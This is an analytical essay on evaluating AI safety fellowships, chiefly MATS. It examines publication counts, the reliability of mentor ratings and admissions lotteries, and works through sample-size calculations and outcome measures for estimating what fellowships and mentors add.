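*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, has the fullest count of fellows' publications, listing how many people in each cohort have at least one. It counts each person once, under the latest cohort they attended, and treats an extension as a separate cohort. The dates below follow from MATS's numbering, in which 5.1 was the extension of April to July 2024 and 10.0 was summer 2026.

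| Main programme | Fellows with a publication: no extension | Fellows with a publication: extension | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 | None recorded yet | 14% |

The difference between 31 of 33 and 12 of 87 is weak evidence that MATS got worse. The 33 had been selected for and finished an extension after the summer 2024 programme, which gave them more time and support. The 87 are a whole cohort, including people who may since have started an extension. A fairer comparison is between 76% for summer 2024 and 14% for winter 2026, but even that difference mostly reflects how long each cohort had to publish. The winter 2026 fellows had had about six months by the tracker's estimate, compared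 with about two years for the summer 2024 fellows.

Excluding the latest cohort, 203 of 295 MATS fellows (69%) have a publication, but this doesn't show that MATS is the reason. For the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor of publishing was reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publication record. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, a model based on application data picked the one who published about three times in four. However, the analysis tested each model on the same people it was fitted to, which inflates its measured accuracy.

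The count also covers papers only. A fellow who wrote three influential posts and no paper would presumably be among the 31% with nothing.

### Do fellows do better on their own topics?

Ma and colleagues found that the most successful protégés had moved away from their mentors' topics. To test this on fellows, an evaluator would need to measure how far each one had moved. The method Liénard and colleagues used to compare abstracts also works on forum posts.

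A toy version counts words. Suppose the words "feature", "probe" and "deception" appear 8, 6 and 0 times per thousand words in a mentor's writing. After the fellowship, Ana uses them 6, 8 and 0 times, and Ben 0, 6 and 8 times. The usual score is cosine similarity:

`similarity = Σ mᵢfᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σfᵢ²)`

`mᵢ` is the mentor's count for each word, and `fᵢ` is the fellow's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for how often each person uses the words overall, and is 10 × 10 for both fellows here. Ana's score is (8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 0 × 0) / 100 = 0.96, and Ben's is (8 × 0 + 6 × 6 + 0 × 8) / 100 = 0.36, so Ben appears far more independent.

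But Ana may have written a paper showing that her mentor's favourite method doesn't work, while Ben may have applied that method, unchanged, to a topic his new employer assigned him. The score measures what people write about, and Ana would use the same vocabulary to disagree with her mentor as to agree.

The problem is worse in a field with few research agendas. Rocket and colleagues reported that 52% of MATS fellows' presentations in winter 2023-24 featured interpretability. Two interpretability researchers who have never met will use many of the same words. If such pairs typically score 0.90, Ana is only 0.06 closer to her mentor than to a stranger in the same area. An evaluator would have to compare each fellow with their own mentor and with other mentors in that area. People also write differently in posts and papers, so a fellow who moves from one to the other could appear to have changed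 topic without doing so.

An evaluator could also look at whom people write with when they enter a topic. *Taking census of physics* (2019) measures the share of physicists whose first paper in a subfield had a coauthor who had already published there. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) gives the experienced researcher a score, which is the share of their coauthors taking up the topic who write their first paper on it with them. If eight of a mentor's collaborators start publishing on interpretability and six write their first paper on it with the mentor, the score is 0.75. Neither measure requires a journal, so an evaluator could include posts. However, fellowships put nearly every newcomer with a mentor, so the score for a fellow's first topic would be high almost by design. It would be more informative for the second topic, which the fellow could have entered alone.

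Even with a good measure, we can't yet test Ma and colleagues' finding in alignment, because it concerned late-career honours. Earlier outcomes could be misleading, since in Zeng and colleagues' data, mentees who kept to their training topics did better at first but worse later. If alignment follows the same pattern, a study of MATS alumni now would show better results for fellows who stayed close to their mentors' topics, including some who would do better to move on.

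## What could fellowships measure to find out?

To find out what its mentors add, a fellowship needs to know how its fellows would have done with other mentors or without the fellowship. Fellowships already collect plenty of data. MATS, for example, asks mentors to rate their fellows, has reviewers grade a research plan, and records publications. These measures help staff run the programme, but they cover only admitted fellows working with the mentors they actually had.

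### What present measures can detect

Mentors at MATS rate each fellow on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the field's aims. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, according to *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions. One general factor explained 62% of the variance in the summer 2024 ratings, and 60%, 66% and 69% in the next three cohorts. If the four ratings were unrelated, the largest factor would explain only about 25%. Shares of 60 to 69% imply an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

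The unsigned analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. But people who are good at research may also know more about the field, and a mentor who is generous on all four scales would produce the same pattern. A second person would need to rate the same fellows to separate these explanations. Until then, the ratings can't reliably show, for example, that a fellow gained skill but not knowledge.

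Fellows' research plans are graded by people other than their mentors, which gives MATS a second assessment of them. In *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, plan grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings: 0.23 in winter 2025 (72 fellows, 95% interval roughly 0.00 to 0.44), 0.11 in summer 2025 (98 fellows, roughly −0.09 to 0.30) and 0.06 in winter 2026 (86 fellows, roughly −0.15 to 0.27). With samples this small, the true correlation may not have changed between cohorts. Plan grades predicted publications no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

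Some of this weakness may come from how fellows treat the plan. MATS reports that in summer 2023 some fellows neglected it because they didn't want an extension or already had funding, and that some mentors told fellows to get on with their research instead. Reviewers may also be grading a real quality that mentors don't care about, such as whether the project would reduce the risks from AI. Either way, a programme that used plan grades to measure its success would learn very little about what mentors think of its fellows or who goes on to publish.

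### Why a mentor's own rating can't reveal a mentor effect

A rating combines at least three things:

`rating = fellow's ability on arrival + mentor's help + mentor's generosity`

Suppose one fellow gets a 9 from her mentor and another gets a 7 from his. She may have arrived as the better researcher, her mentor may have taught her more, or her mentor may just give higher marks. The programme sees only the scores, which combine all three effects. Adding more fellows doesn't solve the problem if they come with new mentors whose marking standards are also unknown.

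Mentors seem to use the scale differently. MATS warned in its summer 2023 report that mentors' judgements of research weren't consistent with one another, because each mentor had their own standards. One mentor commented under the report that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving higher scores unless they were obviously justified.

Mentors may also grade fellows against what they have come to expect. According to the unsigned MATS analysis, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, even though MATS changed how it selected people. The fellows may have been equally good each time, but the averages would look the same if the fellows had improved and the mentors had raised their standards to match. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* acknowledges that nobody can observe quality directly, and that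 MATS measured its stand-ins for quality with different instruments in different cohorts.

Ratings can also affect the outcomes used to check them. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants for the extension, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, the grades given to applicants' plans, and whether applicants had raised outside funding. An extension gives fellows time to finish a paper, so if highly rated fellows publish more, part of the reason may be that their ratings helped them get the extension.

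### Following every finalist

The easiest way for a programme to get a real comparison is to record the scores and admission decision for everyone who reaches the final stage, then check at fixed dates what all of them are doing. This shows how fellows do compared with similar people the programme turned away, and it requires no change to admissions.

MATS would have plenty of people to follow. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 600 reached the last stage, according to the unsigned MATS analysis. Each stream then ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

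Selection makes a fellowship's effect hard to measure, because if the selectors are any good, the people they admit would have done better than those they reject anyway. The NIH study had the same problem, although its selectors had little information about applicants. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, suggests comparing people just above the admission cutoff with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The analyst plots a later outcome, such as having a research job, against the application score. Suppose the share with research jobs rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, but jumps by 15 percentage points at the cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike except that one group got in, so most of the jump is probably the effect of being admitted.

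This works best with a single score and a single cutoff. At MATS, each stream has its own ranking, so the analyst would have to line up the lists at the point where each stream stopped making offers. Among rejected applicants, only the near misses are a fair comparison. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes near misses, who were good enough but lost out for lack of places, from people who need more training or applied to the wrong track.

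Impact Academy tried a version of this with Future Academy, a six-month programme that introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It surveyed the 30 best rejected applicants who weren't already deeply involved in the movement. Fourteen replied, and ten of them had done nothing similar instead. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows said they had changed their careers in ways that would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. But the 71% was only ten people, so three more saying yes would have closed the gap. Replies from the other 16 could also have closed most of it.

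### Drawing lots among near-tied applicants

A lottery removes the selection problem for the people who enter it. The programme would first admit its clear favourites, then hold a lottery among the near-tied applicants, the finalists whom selectors can't confidently rank against one another. These might be the last 20 people who would have received offers and the next 20 on the list. If a stream had two places left and four near-tied applicants, it would draw two of the four names. Staff would follow all 40 people and compare those whose names were drawn with those whose names were not. Anyone who turned down a place would still count as drawn, because people who decline may differ from the rest.

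Allocating places by random draw among borderline applicants measures the effect of a place on those applicants. Any difference between those who get a place and those who don't must come from the place or from chance, and a larger sample reduces the role of chance. The main limitation is that the strongest applicants never enter the draw, so the result may not apply to them.

That may be a serious limitation. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, someone who has worked with ML4Good, which trains people in AI safety, said that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants would also have been the most likely to enter the field without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. A funder could still learn from a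 lottery whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, since the extra places would go to people near the borderline.

No alignment fellowship appears to have published results from an admissions lottery. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a randomised trial, a follow-up of rejected applicants, or any other study with a comparison group. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never released the results.

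Groups connected to effective altruism have tried choosing applicants by lottery. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two. It invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course and 68 of 134 to a one-hour advising call, and rejected the others by email. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reported better results after six months for applicants offered either service. But more of the rejected applicants failed to answer the survey, so the respondents in the two groups were no longer comparable. A reanalysis by the research group Rethink Priorities found effects of similar size, none statistically significant.

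Animal Advocacy Careers then looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't require anyone to answer a survey. The results were encouraging, although it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, when many would not yet have acted on a new plan. An alignment programme could do the same but wait longer.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in four-day workshops, ran a small randomised admissions trial in 2012. It found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. CFAR didn't randomise its next study. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that randomising would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. A workshop with room for everyone would have to turn people away just to run the trial, but a fellowship with five times as many finalists as places already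 turns most of them away.

### Assigning mentors at random

An admissions lottery measures the effect of the whole programme, including its stipend, its office and the other fellows. To measure the effect of mentors separately, a programme would need to vary which mentor each fellow gets.

The programme could ask admitted fellows to name every mentor they would be happy with, and ask mentors to do the same for fellows. Ignoring these preferences would be a bad idea, because a fellow who wants to do theory would waste twelve weeks with a mentor who runs experiments. A computer would list the ways of pairing everyone that respect both sets of answers and pick one at random. If two fellows and two mentors all accept one another, this amounts to a coin toss. Some fellows will have a higher chance than others of getting a particular mentor, so staff would need to record these chances and adjust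 for them in the analysis.

The programme could then compare how fellows do with new and experienced mentors, and with mentors who offer one or two hours a week. The first comparison would directly test Hong and colleagues' findings on advisors' career stage.

Randomly assigning fellows to mentors doesn't randomise the mentors' traits. If most of the experienced mentors study interpretability and most of the new ones study AI control, a difference between their fellows could come from the topic rather than the mentors' experience. Comparing mentors within the same research area would help, but would shrink the sample. Fellows whom only one mentor will accept add nothing to the comparison, and many may currently be in that position because they apply to particular streams.

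### Drawing lots for extensions

Fellows who take an extension publish more than those who leave, but MATS chose them partly for their promise, so they might have published more anyway. If MATS used a lottery to choose among extension applicants it rated about equally, comparing those who got an extension with those who didn't would show what the extra months add.

MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, so it may refuse too few for a useful lottery. It could randomise the length of extensions instead. Among fellows who would accept either length, half would get six months and half twelve, so everyone in the trial would get an extension. If the two groups did equally well, MATS could fund more people for the same money with six-month extensions.

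The date at which a study measures outcomes affects the comparison. Two years after the programme begins, someone with a twelve-month extension has had about nine months to find a job and do independent work, while someone with a six-month extension has had fifteen. Measuring outcomes a fixed time after each extension ends gives both groups the same amount of time for this, but the longer group has then had six more months in total to write papers. A study should report both measurements. It would also need to track informal mentoring, since a mentor may well keep talking to a good fellow whose funding has ended.

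This test can't show whether the first three months are long enough to teach anything, because everyone in it has already had them.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from luck. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is about

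`n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²`

where `p₁` is the share of people without a place who end up in research jobs, `p₂` is the share among people with one, and `p̄` is the average of the two. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets.

If a fellowship place raises research employment from 50% to 70%, the trial needs about 3.72 / 0.2² = 93 people per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, because the effect is squared in the denominator. A cohort with 40 near-tied applicants adds 20 people to each group.

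| Rise in research employment | People per group | Cohorts needed | Years of admissions, at three cohorts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 93 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 50% to 60% | 387 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 75% to 80% | about 1,100 | 55 | 18 |

The last column excludes the time outcomes take to appear. A programme that waited a year after its fifth cohort would know within about three years whether it had a 20-point effect. No single programme could detect a five-point effect in time to use the answer. But if ten programmes each found 20 near-tied applicants twice a year, they would reach 387 applicants per group in about two years, provided they all recorded the same outcomes.

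Studying individual mentors is much harder. MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If every fellow had exactly one mentor and every mentor had at least one fellow, at least 80 of the mentors would have only one. When that fellow does well, nobody can tell whether the mentor was good or the fellow was. Detecting a 20-point difference between two particular mentors would take 93 fellows each. At 1.2 fellows per cohort and three cohorts a year, a mentor would need 26 years to reach that number.

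A programme might settle for estimating how much mentors vary in general, by checking whether fellows who share a mentor have more similar outcomes than fellows who don't. One cohort would still be too small. With 20 mentors who have two fellows each, the margin of error on the correlation between outcomes of fellows with the same mentor would be about ±0.44, so mentors could explain almost none of the variation or a large part of it.

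Comparing types of mentor is more manageable. If a fellowship randomly assigned 60 fellows to new mentors and 60 to experienced ones, it could detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in employment, or half a standard deviation in a test score, with a single cohort. It could detect smaller differences by combining several cohorts.

### Outcomes for each mechanism

Organisers can easily check whether fellows are employed, but that doesn't show which part of the programme worked, so each of the five mechanisms needs its own measure.

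| Mechanism | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill | A research proposal written alone and scored blind | Before, at the end, and a year later |
| Judgement of problems | Forecasts of which projects will succeed | Before and at the end, scored about 18 months later |
| Contacts | Collaborators the fellow still works with when the mentor isn't involved | After one and three years |
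| Borrowed reputation | Offers from employers who know the mentor, and from those who don't | After one year |
| Commitment | Research jobs and independent projects | After one, three and five years |

To measure skill, the programme could use a scoring rubric like the one Feldon and colleagues used for biology students. Fellows would choose from questions their mentor hasn't worked on, so they couldn't hand in the mentor's ideas. They would need a different set of questions each time, in case seeing the same ones twice was enough to improve their answers. CFAR dealt with that problem by asking some questions only once, to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half after it. The resulting samples were too small for Keys to detect three of the four reasoning errors he was studying. It would be better for everyone to answer both sets, with half taking set A first and the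 other half set B.

AI writing tools are a newer complication. According to the unsigned MATS analysis, reviewers already seem to mark down applications that look AI-written, and it recommends a clearer policy. A before-and-after test would be fairest if everyone had the same tools and the same few hours, then answered questions about their proposals in person.

Measuring scores like these would also take fewer participants than measuring employment. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group. If scores before and after the programme correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first score would reduce that to about 32 per group, which the lottery could supply in two cohorts. The applicants not selected in the lottery would have to write proposals too, and the programme should pay them for it.

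Fellowships could measure judgement by asking fellows to read 20 short descriptions of projects that other people are about to start and give the probability that each will succeed. The fellowship would need to define success in advance, such as another research group building on the result within 18 months. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. If 30% of projects succeed, someone who answers 30% every time scores 0.21 without telling good projects from bad ones. A fellow with good judgement should score lower than that, and a good mentor should lower the fellow's score further.

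People could do well on this test by predicting fashions rather than spotting important problems, but it is still better than asking fellows how much their taste has improved. MATS already uses a research-taste test in admissions. Fellows could retake a version of it at the end of the fellowship, which would give a faster but less independent answer.

MATS has started to measure fellows' contacts. In summer 2023, it asked fellows before and after the research phase how many people in the field they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and the median answer rose by 4.5. This rise needs a comparison group, since applicants rejected by Future Academy also roughly doubled their useful contacts. The question also doesn't measure whether fellows work with the people they could ask for advice. A year later, the programme could count the people a fellow met through the mentor and now works with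 on something that doesn't involve the mentor.

Borrowed reputation is hard to observe from outside because the important messages are private. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. The answers would also help show whether the fellowship filled a position that would have stayed empty.

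A programme should count research jobs and alignment research jobs separately, and the person classifying them shouldn't know which applicants got a place. The programme should also record whether each fellow has finished a project that their mentor neither proposed nor supervised. Comparing the text of that project with the mentor's work would show whether the fellow had moved to new topics. Unanswered survey questions should be recorded as missing. The unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey counted anyone who left the funding question blank as having received no funding, so it may understate the funding rate.

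None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had specified its outcomes before a cohort began. Doing so takes very little effort, and it stops a programme from later choosing whichever definition of "working in AI safety" makes its results look best. People who run a programme can do this themselves. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen all held leadership roles at GAIN, and they publicly registered their randomised trial of its mentoring programme, along with the analysis plan.

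### Objections to drawing lots

Kidd argued against randomising in his replies to the audit. He expects very capable AI within a few years and thinks every cohort matters, so admitting even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm, particularly by wasting the best mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows. Kidd calls them MATS's main client and says MATS cannot make them work with people they don't want.

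He is right that a programme can't impose a lottery on its mentors. But a mentor who has ranked ten people and can take two may be fairly indifferent between the second and the third. The evidence suggests such rankings are weak. In *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Each figure is based on 55 to 67 fellows, and random numbers would have explained about 10% on average. The page concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

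That conclusion is a little too strong, because the ratings again cover only people who got in. But a lottery near the borderline would probably do little harm. Suppose selectors can pick the better of two near-tied applicants 60% of the time. A coin toss would pick the better one 50% of the time, so in a draw for 20 places, about two more places would go to the weaker applicant. MATS could also leave any mentor who objects out of the lottery.

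Other people in the discussion worried about fairness, since an applicant good enough for a place could lose it to chance at an important point in their career. One reply was to announce the rules in advance and give unsuccessful applicants a certificate saying that they had been selected but had lost the draw. The certificate would also change what the trial measures. If it impressed employers as much as the fellowship did, both groups would have the credential, and the difference between them would come mostly from what happened during the fellowship. This would help a programme find out whether it teaches people anything.

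A lottery works less well for a programme that admits everyone above a fixed standard. The same commenter says ML4Good sometimes does this, so a cohort might have 15 people because only 15 were good enough. Drawing lots among those 15 would leave places empty. The programme could instead follow the people just below the standard.

Rejected applicants may also join other fellowships. Suppose 30% of them do, and the other programmes are just as effective. If a place raises research employment from 50% to 70%, the rejected group will end up at 56%, and the measured effect will be 14 points instead of 20. The trial would then need 186 people per group, or ten cohorts instead of five. The 14-point figure is still right for a funder who wants to know the effect of closing one programme while the others stay open. To estimate the effect of fellowships compared with no fellowship, researchers would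 need to record who went elsewhere and adjust for it.

The objection that employment isn't impact is harder to answer. Some fellows may only displace equally good candidates, and Kidd points out that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The benefits may also be very uneven. If one fellow in 60 produces half of a programme's value, a trial with 93 people per group would include only one or two such people in each, so it could not reliably detect whether the programme had produced them. No affordable trial will measure impact of that kind. But programmes are meant to have their impact by making people better researchers or bringing them into the field sooner, and a trial can measure both. If a programme did neither for applicants near the borderline, its organisers would have to argue that it works very differently for the best applicants.

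The cost of follow-up is a weaker objection. Impact Academy offered rejected applicants a $20 gift card for a survey, and a programme could pay considerably more. Surveying 200 people from five cohorts three times, at $50 a survey, would cost $30,000 plus staff time. For comparison, MATS budgeted $27,000 for one summer fellow's stipend and computing. Kidd's concern about time is more serious, since a trial that takes seven years may finish too late to matter. This is a good reason to start with outcomes that can be measured soon, such as proposal scores, and to look at cohorts that have already finished.

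### What a small programme could start now

A programme with 12 fellows can't run a useful lottery alone, but it can collect data that several programmes could combine. It could start by asking applicants to tick a box on the application form if they agree to let it use their answers for research and check on their careers later. Thomas-Walters notes that programmes shouldn't reuse old application scores for a new purpose without fresh consent or a documented legal basis.

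Two people should score each finalist separately before they discuss them. If their scores often differ by a full point, the programme has little reason to think that a finalist who scores 7.5 is better than one who scores 7.2. The size of these differences shows roughly how many finalists are nearly tied, and so whether a lottery would ever be worthwhile. Staff should save the scores and rankings as they stood on the day of the decision.

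The programme could then ask 30 finalists for a short proposal before it announces its decisions, and for another after the fellowship ends. If two scorers each read all 60 proposals at 20 minutes per proposal, they would need 40 hours in total. A year later, someone who doesn't know who got in could spend a day or two looking up all 30 people's jobs and publications.

Older programmes can do part of this with past cohorts, because they already have the scores and many of the outcomes are public. ML4Good said in reply to the audit that it would aim to publish a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS could learn more from its own records than any other programme could, because it has had several cohorts with hundreds of rejected finalists, some rejected more than two years ago.
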